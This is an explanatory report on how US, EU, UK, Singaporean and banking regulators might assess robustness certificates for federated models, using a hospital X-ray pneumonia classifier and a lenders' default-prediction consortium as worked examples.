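In the United States, the sponsor applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Three FDA guidance documents are relevant to a robustness certificate. They are recommendations, so a sponsor may take another approach that satisfies the law.

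The most relevant document is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which was published as a draft in January 2025 and is still not final. FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, and the security company Blue Goat Cyber described the document as a draft in October 2026.

The other two are final. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers later changes to an authorised model, and its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) covers attacks. The February revision of the cybersecurity guidance was a minor update to match new quality management rules, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). Some cybersecurity duties are binding, because since 2023 US law has required sponsors to show how they secure any device whose software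 can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack.

### Tests and controls instead of proofs

In the draft, FDA asks sponsors to assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", in proportion to the risk. It doesn't specify how large a change to consider or which method to use. For inputs designed to mislead a model, it suggests adversarial training (training on misleading examples) and strict checks on incoming data. For poisoned training data, it suggests authenticating and cleaning the data, looking for anomalies and using cryptographic fingerprints to detect alterations. The minimum security tests are penetration testing, in which experts try to break in, and fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed inputs. Neither the validation section nor the cybersecurity section mentions formal proof.

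A sponsor can submit a robustness certificate to FDA, whose cybersecurity guidance allows unlisted security controls if the manufacturer documents them and traces each one to the risk it addresses. The guidance also asks for a boundary analysis and the reasons for the assumed boundaries. A certified radius is a boundary of this kind because it marks where the protection ends.

The guidance also separates safety risks from security risks. Engineers can often estimate how often a part will fail, but past incidents are a poor guide to how often someone will attack. FDA therefore asks how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, not how likely an attack is. An input certificate suits this approach because it covers every change within the limit and needs no estimate of how often attacks occur. The certificate's failure probability concerns only the sampling, so a sponsor who presented it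 as the chance of a successful attack would mislead the reviewer.

The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or resend data. Such an attacker could replace the whole X-ray, a change far beyond a certified limit of 0.5. The hospital needs digital signatures on its images to detect this, whether or not it has a certificate.

FDA also wants to know how a manufacturer would prevent an attack from harming many patients at once. Every buyer of the X-ray classifier would use the same model, so one backdoor could affect patients at every hospital. A voting certificate would address this risk, but it wouldn't cover Version 200, which is a single averaged model. The sponsor would have to submit a voting classifier instead or rely on audits and other controls against a dishonest member.

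FDA reviewers seem to be paying more attention to data poisoning. HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic increase in FDA questions about data control and poisoning, even for devices whose only connection is a USB port. This is one law firm's impression from its own cases, and it doesn't show how reviewers would respond to a certificate.

### Whose images, and from which hospitals

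In the draft, FDA lists federated learning among the training methods a sponsor should describe and sets no special rules for it. The description should let a competent practitioner build an equivalent model. For the classifier, the description would include the number of rounds, each hospital's weight in the average, the local training settings and any noise or clipping.

The sponsor should also name every clinical site, give the dates of its data and explain how the true diagnosis was established. If clinicians made the diagnosis, the sponsor should report how many there were, their qualifications, whether they worked independently and how often they disagreed. Hospitals can supply these facts without releasing any images, though they may define pneumonia differently.

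FDA says that test data should generally come from sites that didn't help develop the model. All 1,200 test images come from the twelve hospitals that trained it, so the 936 certified images are supporting evidence at best. The sponsor needs to repeat the certification at outside hospitals.

FDA suggests that three geographically diverse US sites may be enough for clinical validation. Three sites are too few to support a statistical claim about all hospitals. Even if a classifier passed at three randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 63% of all hospitals, with 95% confidence. The sites do help a reviewer judge whether the test patients resemble the intended ones. If many of the test images come from abroad, the sponsor also has to explain how those patients and their care compare with those in the US.

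Separate data can also hide a misleading pattern. FDA warns about studies in which one instrument produced all the images of diseased patients, because a model can learn to recognise the instrument. Suppose the referral centre, where 18% of X-rays show pneumonia, uses one manufacturer's scanners, and the outpatient hospital, where 3% do, uses another's. An image from the first manufacturer is six times as likely to show pneumonia. The shared model could learn this from how each scanner sharpens edges, but neither hospital could see the pattern in its own data. A certificate wouldn't expose it either, because a prediction based on the scanner can be very stable.

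Two of FDA's suggestions need care in a federation. FDA lists secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties train a model without revealing their data to one another, as a possible control against forged data. Secure aggregation, one form of it, makes a forged update harder to find unless each hospital also proves some property of its update. FDA also suggests differential privacy and asks sponsors to explain its effect on accuracy. With only twelve hospitals, the noise needed to limit the influence of a whole institution would probably ruin the model.

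An earlier authorisation could help the sponsor, because in FDA's common 510(k) procedure a sponsor shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The sponsor could search the public summaries of FDA's decisions for devices trained by federated learning, or for decisions that relied on a robustness certificate. But FDA tells companies to leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of these summaries, so a company may have used federated training even if the summary doesn't mention it.

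### The European Union

A classifier sold in the EU must comply with the Medical Device Regulation. The Regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably, and its developers to follow the state of the art in risk management, information security and testing, but it sets no measure of robustness. Software that informs a diagnosis normally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that EU countries designate to assess devices. The need for this approval also makes the classifier a high-risk system under the AI Act.

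Article 15 of the AI Act is closer to what a certificate proves. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and it requires providers to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't require a formal proof or set a minimum size of change that a system must withstand. A certificate could support a claim of compliance, but the provider would still have to argue that the certified radius is appropriate.

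A 2026 amendment delayed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime, so manufacturers still need evidence of safety and performance. In 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board issued joint guidance that treats the two laws as complementary. A manufacturer can put the evidence for both in one technical file.

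The AI Act's non-binding introductory text describes federated learning, though not by name, as technology that brings algorithms to the data and trains them without copying the raw data. But the Act also requires providers to document where their data came from and to test on data that represent the intended patients and setting.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act gives notified bodies full access to the training and test data they need for an assessment, remotely if necessary. A sponsor can't grant access to images that other hospitals hold, so the federation's contract has to let an assessor work inside each hospital's systems. If one hospital refused, the assessor might be unable to finish the assessment.

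Technical standards may eventually define part of what "appropriate" means. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to support the Act. Authorities will presume that a system following one of these standards meets the requirements the standard covers, but only after the European Commission cites the final version in the EU's Official Journal.

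One international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof, to assess the robustness of neural networks. For example, engineers can specify a range of inputs and prove that the network's answer stays the same throughout it. The interval bounds that a lender could use on a small loan model fit this approach. Randomized smoothing fits less well because it relies on sampling. The standard gives a sponsor a recognised vocabulary and method, but the sponsor still has to choose a range of inputs that matters to patients.

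### The United Kingdom

The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), applies device regulations that date from 2002 and don't mention neural networks. In 2021, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles call for representative data, test sets independent of the training data, and monitoring after release, but don't mention formal proof.

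The UK's approach is still changing. In October 2026, US and UK officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. An X-ray classifier that returns one of two labels isn't generative, so those talks may not affect it much. A sponsor could reasonably prepare the same evidence of independent testing for the UK as for the US and ask MHRA early whether it wants a certificate.

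### Why a reviewer might accept a certificate

A reviewer can check a certificate by repeating the calculation with the same model, X-ray, noise level and recorded random seed, and should get the same vote. If an outside test hospital can't release its images, the reviewer or an auditor can run the calculation there.

A proof of robustness also stays useful for longer than a test. The FDA expects weaknesses to become easier to exploit over a device's life. A better attack program might fool the model on X-rays where today's programs fail, but a proof will still hold for those X-rays as long as the hospital uses the same model and software. This is an advantage for a device that hospitals may keep for ten years.

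The claim is also precise enough that a reviewer can show it to be false or question its scope, for example by asking why the limit is 0.5 and not 2, or why the sponsor left out rotations.

### Why a reviewer might refuse

The 0.5 limit may have little to do with what happens in a hospital, because ordinary scanner noise and a slight brightening of the whole X-ray both exceed it. FDA wants sponsors to assess foreseeable changes like these, so sponsors have to test them separately.

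Signing images is a simpler control against deliberate tampering than the certificate. If every scanner signs its images, the hospital can detect any later alteration, however small. The certificate is most useful where signatures are missing, for instance when older scanners can't produce them. Even there it covers only subtle changes, and an intruder who can retouch an X-ray has no reason to stay within the certified limit of 0.5.

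Smoothing can also harm patients when there is no attack. Suppose the ordinary classifier detects 92% of pneumonias and the smoothed one 88%, because the added noise hides faint shadows. For every 1,000 patients with pneumonia, the hospitals would miss 40 more. The FDA warns that measures against security risks should not create new safety risks, and vice versa. The sponsor has no reliable estimate of how many attacks smoothing would prevent, so it can't weigh that benefit against the 40 additional missed cases.

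The hospitals could avoid most of this loss by using the ordinary classifier for diagnosis and the smoothed one as an alarm. Suppose both read an X-ray correctly and the smoothed classifier's answer is certified. If someone then changes the X-ray by up to 0.5 and misleads the ordinary classifier, the smoothed one should still give the original answer or abstain. The software can send every disagreement and abstention to a radiologist. This would give radiologists extra work, since the two classifiers will also disagree on some unaltered X-rays.

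A certificate also doesn't show whether the software helps doctors, since a stable answer may still be of no use to a radiologist. FDA says that studies comparing clinicians with and without the software are typically the main evidence for imaging tools that assist a diagnosis. Such a study has to use the system that hospitals will run, including its abstentions, because a tool that often declines to answer might slow radiologists down.

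Even a good result may be hard to interpret. The FDA wants sponsors to set success criteria in advance and justify them clinically. Studies of radiologists can support a target for the detection rate, but a target for the share of pneumonias certified at 0.5 is much harder to justify, because this figure has no direct link to patients' recovery.

The reviewer also can't confirm that the twelve hospitals trained the model on correctly labelled data from real patients. She can recalculate a certificate for an outside test image, but the certificate remains valid even if the model was badly trained. She has to rely on audits, signed records and the outside tests instead. Regulators are therefore most likely to accept the certificate as additional cybersecurity evidence, with a clinical study supporting the main claim that the device works.

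### The X-ray certificate in a submission

Suppose the sponsor chooses the smoothed classifier for diagnosis and tests Version 200 at three US hospitals outside the federation. Each hospital supplies 200 X-rays with pneumonia and 200 without, drawn at random from its records. The sponsor needs separate figures for the two groups because the main hazard is missing a case of pneumonia.

Before the test, the sponsor sets two goals to be met with 95% confidence. The classifier should correctly read and certify at least 60% of pneumonias and at least 70% of clear images, for changes of up to 0.5. Each goal gets half of the 5% chance of error. With 600 images in each group, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so the sponsor needs at least 394 certified pneumonias and 454 certified clear images.

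| Hospital | Pneumonias certified, out of 200 | Clear images certified, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 168 |
| B | 146 | 163 |
| C | 124 | 157 |
| Total | 420 of 600 (70%) | 488 of 600 (81%) |

In this invented test, the classifier meets both goals, with lower bounds of 64% for pneumonias and 75% for clear images. These bounds apply to a population in which each hospital supplies a third of the patients in each group. The certificates' failure probability of 0.001 slightly reduces the overall confidence.

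The FDA also asks for results by hospital and by equipment. Hospital C took 100 of its pneumonia images with portable machines and 100 with fixed ones. Certification succeeded for 48 of the portable-machine images and 76 of the fixed-machine images. The sponsor has to report this weakness even if the classifier meets the overall goals, and may need to exclude portable machines from the approved use.

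The certificate would then enter the submission in several places:

| Step | Entry for the X-ray classifier | Part of the FDA submission |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An intruder retouches an X-ray in the archive, the classifier misses the pneumonia and treatment starts late | Risk management file and threat model |
| Claim | Version 200 correctly reads and certifies at least 64% of pneumonias under any pixel change of total size up to 0.5 | Cybersecurity |
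| Evidence | Results from the three outside hospitals, noise settings, random seeds and an independent repeat of a sample | Performance testing and cybersecurity |
| Remaining risk | Pneumonias without a certificate, changes above 0.5, weaker results on portable machines, and poisoned training | Risk management file, cybersecurity and labelling |
| Retraining | Permitted changes, tests for each new version and conditions for release | Change control plan |

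The claim should use the same fields as the certificate template, including the software that prepares the image. FDA wants to know about any difference between the version a sponsor tested and the one it releases. If the clinical study used 10,000 noisy copies per X-ray and the released product used 100, the released product would abstain more often than the one the doctors tested.

The sponsor should also measure repeatability, since a smoothed classifier may answer once and abstain the next time on the same X-ray. This does not invalidate the certificate, but it is confusing to a doctor who repeats a reading. Running every test image twice would show how often it happens.

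The label should describe the remaining risks in plain words, since few doctors will know what a total pixel change of 0.5 means. It could state that in testing, mathematical checks protected 70% of correctly labelled pneumonia images against very slight retouching, and that these checks don't cover exposure changes, scanner noise or replaced images. It should give the lower figure for portable machines beside the average.

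### Planning for the next version

The hospitals may want to retrain the model every year, and each retrained model will lack a certificate. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers can use a predetermined change control plan to avoid a new submission for each significant modification. Such a plan can cover the yearly retraining. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, it should describe the modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact.

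For the X-ray classifier, the modification could be retraining on new images from the same twelve hospitals with the same network, noise level and image software. The method would be to certify each new version on 1,200 fresh X-rays from outside hospitals. The impact assessment would compare the new version's detection rates, abstentions and certified shares with the current version's, for every hospital and type of scanner. If a new version missed a goal, the hospitals would keep the old one.

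The plan should also limit how many versions of the model the hospitals can test. A version that falls just short of one of the goals can have up to a 2.5% chance of passing that goal's test by luck. If the hospitals trained 20 such versions and tested each on new images, the chance that at least one passed could reach about 40%. They could divide the permitted error among a fixed number of attempts, or use other data to choose one version before using the outside test set.

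Some changes, such as fine-tuning by a single hospital, don't belong in this plan. A new member brings new scanners, new patients and another possible source of poisoning, so the sponsor should either describe in advance how it would admit new members or make a separate submission.

Hospitals have to monitor the model in use between versions. The FDA suggests tracking changes in patients, disease rates and input data. For a smoothed classifier, the abstention rate is a convenient signal. If it rises from 1% to 5% in a month, a scanner may have changed, or someone may be altering images. The certificates remain valid in either case, but the hospital should inspect the system.

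The AI Act has a comparable rule for systems that keep learning after release. A change that the provider specified and the assessor reviewed at the start doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't trigger a new assessment. The hospitals could write one retraining plan for both markets, but an EU assessor might still ask for access to the new training images.

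## What financial supervisors could accept

The twelve hospitals need permission to sell their classifier, but a bank can usually start using a loan model without asking its supervisor, the authority that examines whether banks operate safely and lawfully. The bank needs advance approval mainly for models that calculate how much capital it must hold. For other models, examiners later review how the bank tested and controlled them. The first person to judge a robustness certificate is therefore likely to be the bank's own validator, who checks the model but did not build it.

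### What a validator looks for

US banks followed one document on model risk, SR 11-7, from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when three federal agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

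The new guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding. Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance covers conventional machine learning, including the lenders' model of default, but not generative AI or AI agents. The agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In November 2026, one of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic systems. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists credit decisions and fraud detection among the uses the framework covers. The framework might apply to the lenders' model if an AI agent used the model to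 grant loans.

The US agencies divide validation into three parts: examining the model's design, assumptions and data (conceptual soundness), comparing its predictions with what later happened (outcomes analysis), and checking for changes in customers, products or markets that make the model less reliable (ongoing monitoring). The agencies also want "effective challenge", which means criticism from independent experts with enough influence in the bank to get a model changed.

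A certificate belongs mainly under conceptual soundness, because it shows how far an answer depends on particular inputs or training records. It can't replace outcomes analysis. Suppose the model predicts an average default probability of 3% for 1,000 approved loans, but 60 borrowers default instead of the expected 30. Every certificate for those approvals may still be valid, even though the model badly underestimated the risk.

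In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out five principles, which cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. It applies only to firms approved to calculate their capital with internal models, as the regulator's *PS6/23* (2023) explains. Within those firms, it covers every model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology. The Financial Conduct Authority plans no new AI rules. In October 2026, it reported that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve their uses of AI, according to The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

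In July 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models, the models that the large banks it supervises use to calculate their capital requirements. The ECB expects banks to be able to explain machine-learning models adequately and to justify any extra complexity with better performance. A bank that replaced one model with five voting models would therefore have to show that the protection was worth the added complexity.

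### When competitors build the model

Suppose ten lenders jointly train a model to predict loan defaults, and a validator at one of them has to decide whether her bank should use it. She can inspect her own bank's loan records, but the other nine lenders hold the rest, along with any notes on why they excluded certain loans or how they filled in missing incomes. If the employee who made those choices has left, even that lender may be unable to explain them.

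The other lenders compete with her bank. They may refuse to disclose default rates by type of borrower, because the figures show which customers are profitable, and competition law may limit what they can share. One of them could also gain by corrupting the model. If it added false records that made self-employed borrowers look risky, the other nine would turn those borrowers away, and it could then ignore the model and lend to them itself.

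Effective challenge is also harder, because a validator who finds a fault can lead her own bank to refuse the model, but the bank can't force nine competitors to retrain it. If all ten use the model, one error affects them all. The US agencies ask each bank to consider how its own models might fail together because they share data or methods. That review wouldn't measure the combined effect of one faulty model at ten banks.

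The rules on outside suppliers come closest to the validator's situation. The US agencies accept that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but they still expect the bank to understand the model's design and development data, validate the product, and compare its results with outcomes. The Federal Reserve text counts parameter values, which federated lenders exchange, among third-party products. But each lender in the consortium is both supplier and customer, unlike a bank that buys from a vendor.

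The agencies also allow an outside party to validate the model. The ten lenders could hire one validator to inspect the records at every lender and report to all of them without passing on any data. Each bank would still have to judge whether the model suits its own borrowers.

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation lets banks estimate default risk from data pooled across institutions. The other institutions' rating systems must be similar to the bank's own, and the pool must represent the loans for which the bank uses it. The bank remains responsible for its rating system and must understand it well enough to monitor and audit it. A federation never gathers the data in one place, so the validator would have to establish similarity from summaries or an auditor's report. It is an open question whether a supervisor would accept that evidence.

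Two other sets of EU rules affect the consortium. The AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, which makes the robustness duties in Article 15 relevant. This category excludes fraud detection. Data protection law gives applicants a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In 2025, it held that applicants can demand an intelligible account of how such a system used their data. A robustness certificate can show that a small change in income would not reverse a refusal, but it doesn't explain why the applicant was refused.

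The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, covers outside suppliers of computing services. If a company runs the coordinating server for a critical function, the lenders' contracts with it must include rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance, such as a report from an auditor all ten lenders accept. The Act probably helps less against a dishonest member, because a bank that only sends training updates may not count as a supplier of computing services.

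The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines in October 2026 that cover every financial institution and every form of AI. Institutions remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate. If they can't bring the risk of that AI within their own limits, they should consider restricting, suspending or replacing it (The Business Times, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). They also need an inventory that includes details of the training data, and stricter controls for credit decisions (The Straits Times, *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, 2026). The expectations on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and those on controls throughout a system's life start a year later.

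The MAS draft of November 2025 included a proposal that suits joint training. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, institutions would test third-party AI on their own data, with compensatory tests where the vendor discloses too little. A validator who can't see the other lenders' records could offer a recomputed certificate as one such test. It would make up for some of the missing information about how the model behaves, but not about where its data came from.

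### What federated finance projects have tested

Researchers from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, the Royal Bank of Canada and the security company DeepTempo simulated five banks for *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*. Each bank had 200,000 artificial payments, 0.5% to 0.6% of them fraudulent, and a different mix of frauds. The banks trained a small neural network by federated averaging.

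The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which is high only if the model catches most frauds and most of its alarms are correct. After 20 rounds, the federated model averaged 0.903, compared with 0.643 for models that banks trained alone and 0.925 for one trained on pooled data. Some banks scored above 0.94 on frauds missing from their own training data. The features that influenced the model most matched the rules used to create the frauds. The researchers presented this match as support for the explainability that SR 11-7 required, about a month before the agencies replaced that document.

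They assumed that every bank was honest and did not test poisoned training. They added noise to protect the privacy of individual records, which lowered the F1 score after 100 rounds from 0.920 to 0.879 at a privacy limit ε of 10, and to 0.791 at an ε of 1. In principle, the same noise could certify the model's answers against altered records, but it would give almost no protection here. At an ε of 10, one altered record can multiply the probability of the wrong answer by about 22,000. With two possible answers, the model would need an average confidence above 99.998% across training runs to tolerate that one record. At an ε of 1, it would need about 82% to tolerate one altered record and 97.5% to tolerate three. Including the small extra allowance δ, which these figures ignore, would make the requirement stricter.

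Swift and its 13 institutions ran the federated trial that doubled the detection of known frauds, and another in which they checked intelligence about suspicious accounts in real time. One technology partner was Google Cloud, where Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) had announced that the federated system would learn from historic fraud. Swift's announcement doesn't mention a robustness certificate or a test with a dishonest participant.

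In Project Aurora (2023), the Bank for International Settlements tested related methods by hiding money-laundering networks in artificial payment data. Joint analysis across banks and countries detected more of the laundering than analysis at single banks. The comparison did not test whether joint analysis would still work if a bank supplied false data.

In an older arrangement, banks avoid the validator's problem by sharing the records themselves. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025) describes how the company Jaywing brought major UK banks together in 2004 to share data on fraudulent applications. A validator with access to such data could check directly for false or duplicate cases.

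### The validator's file on the loan model

In a hypothetical validation, the ten lenders form five groups of two. Each group trains a small model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. Version 7 takes the median of the five estimates and approves the applicant if it is below 5%.

The consortium sends the validator two deterministic certificates. The first covers altered applicant fields, within the template's limits of 10% on income and €200 on monthly expenses. The second covers corrupted training records and guarantees that the approval would stand whatever records any one lender had used.

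She starts with one application. The table shows each group's estimate and the highest estimate that interval bounds allow when income and expenses stay within their limits.

| Group | Estimate on the stated figures | Highest estimate within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| B | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| C | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| D | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| E | 6.0% | 7.8% |

The median estimate is 3.5%, so Version 7 approves the loan. If the altered fields stay within their limits, the median can't exceed 4.4%. As in the earlier example of a median vote, one dishonest lender can raise it to at most 4.0%. Both certificates are therefore correct.

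The separate figures don't cover the case where an applicant misstates her finances and a lender also corrupts its records. If both happened here, the median could be as high as 5.3%, and an honestly trained model might have refused the loan. So the validator asks the consortium to report a joint figure as well.

She then repeats the calculations on 500 recent applications to her own bank, which mainly serves first-time borrowers. Version 7 approves 300 of them.

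| Certificate for an approved loan | Consortium's test, 1,400 approvals | Her bank, 300 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Altered fields | 1,190 (85%) | 186 (62%) |
| One lender's records corrupted | 1,120 (80%) | 171 (57%) |
| Both at once | 840 (60%) | 108 (36%) |

Her bank's results are much lower, perhaps because applicants without a credit history are closer to the 5% threshold. Her bank would have been wrong to rely on the consortium's 85%, even though it was correct for the consortium's test applications.

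The bank can also use the certificates to decide which applicants' documents to check. For the 114 approvals without a certificate for altered fields, it can ask for payslips and bank statements before it lends. The bank doesn't have to assume that the other lenders are honest to use the certificates this way, because they apply to the finished models. In the rest of her file, the validator separates what she can check from what depends on the consortium.

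| Question | What she can check at her bank | What depends on the consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Are the field certificates correct? | The interval bounds for every application | Nothing, once she has the five models and their software |
| Are the limits of 10% and €200 realistic? | Stated figures against her customers' payslips | Errors at other lenders, if her own sample is small |
| Does the median tolerate one false group? | The five estimates and their order | Nothing |
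| Can one dishonest lender affect only one group? | Her own bank's training and connections | Separate training, separate ownership and no shared corrupt supplier |
| Are the training records sound? | Her own bank's records | The other nine lenders' records and their definitions of default |
| Does the model predict defaults well? | Its predictions against her bank's loans | Results for borrowers her bank rarely sees |

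If the consortium had used CRFL, a noise-based method that its developers tested on Lending Club loans, she could have recounted the votes of the noisy models, but she could not have confirmed how much a dishonest lender had enlarged its update. Cryptographic proofs could answer some questions about the calculations, but they could not show whether the loans were real.

She might approve Version 7 for use with document checks, subject to an outside audit of the groups. She should also record in the model inventory that every new version needs new certificates. If her bank needed the model urgently, the US guidance would allow the bank to start using it before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its use, such as beginning with small loans.

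### Stated limits and stress tests

Certificates fit the way banks already test models. The US agencies' examples of model testing include using alternative assumptions and data from other periods. The EU's capital rules require banks with approved credit-risk models to test the effect of severe but plausible recessions. Such a stress test calculates the losses under a specified scenario. A certificate's conditions are also specified in advance, but it covers every combination within a range instead of one scenario or a few. Lenders could therefore add the field certificate to a validation file without creating a new kind of review.

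Supervisors already expect documentation for stress tests too. Since April 2026, UK firms with internal-model approval have had to assess their management of stress-test models against SS1/23, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026). A bank using certificates in a stress test would need to record the limits, the model version and the reasons for choosing them, much as in the certificate template.

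The field certificate deserves more weight than the certificate for training records, because the validator can reproduce all of its arithmetic. A supervisor could reasonably accept it as evidence that the approvals it covers don't depend on small misstatements. The training certificate can support a similar conclusion only after an audit of the consortium.

Fraudsters, however, don't have to stay within a stated limit. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* describes how criminals move to providers with weaker controls when one UK bank tightens its checks, especially in scams that persuade customers to send money themselves and in networks of accounts that pass on stolen money. Dishonest loan applicants could also change tactics. Suppose 80 out of 100 overstate their income within the certified limit and 20 forge payslips to double it. If the bank learns to catch small overstatements and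 the proportions reverse, the certificate covers only a quarter as many dishonest applicants as before, although its proof is unchanged. The bank would need monitoring to detect the change.

A recession causes a different problem, because the model can fail even when every applicant's figures stay within the limits. Suppose a borrower reports the same income and expenses as last year, but her employer is now likely to close. Version 7 still estimates a default probability of 3.5%, while the true figure for borrowers like her has risen to 8%. Her approval is certified, but the bank would not want to make the loan if it knew the true figure. It needs recent outcomes, economic forecasts and stress tests to detect the higher risk.

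The bank might respond by lowering its approval threshold from 5% to 4%. This would void both certificates, because they assume the old threshold. The applicant in the validator's example would still be approved at 3.5%. But her estimate could reach 4.4% within the limits on income and expenses, and one dishonest lender could raise it from 3.5% to 4.0%, which is not below the new threshold. Her approval would therefore have neither certificate, and the bank would have to check her documents before lending.
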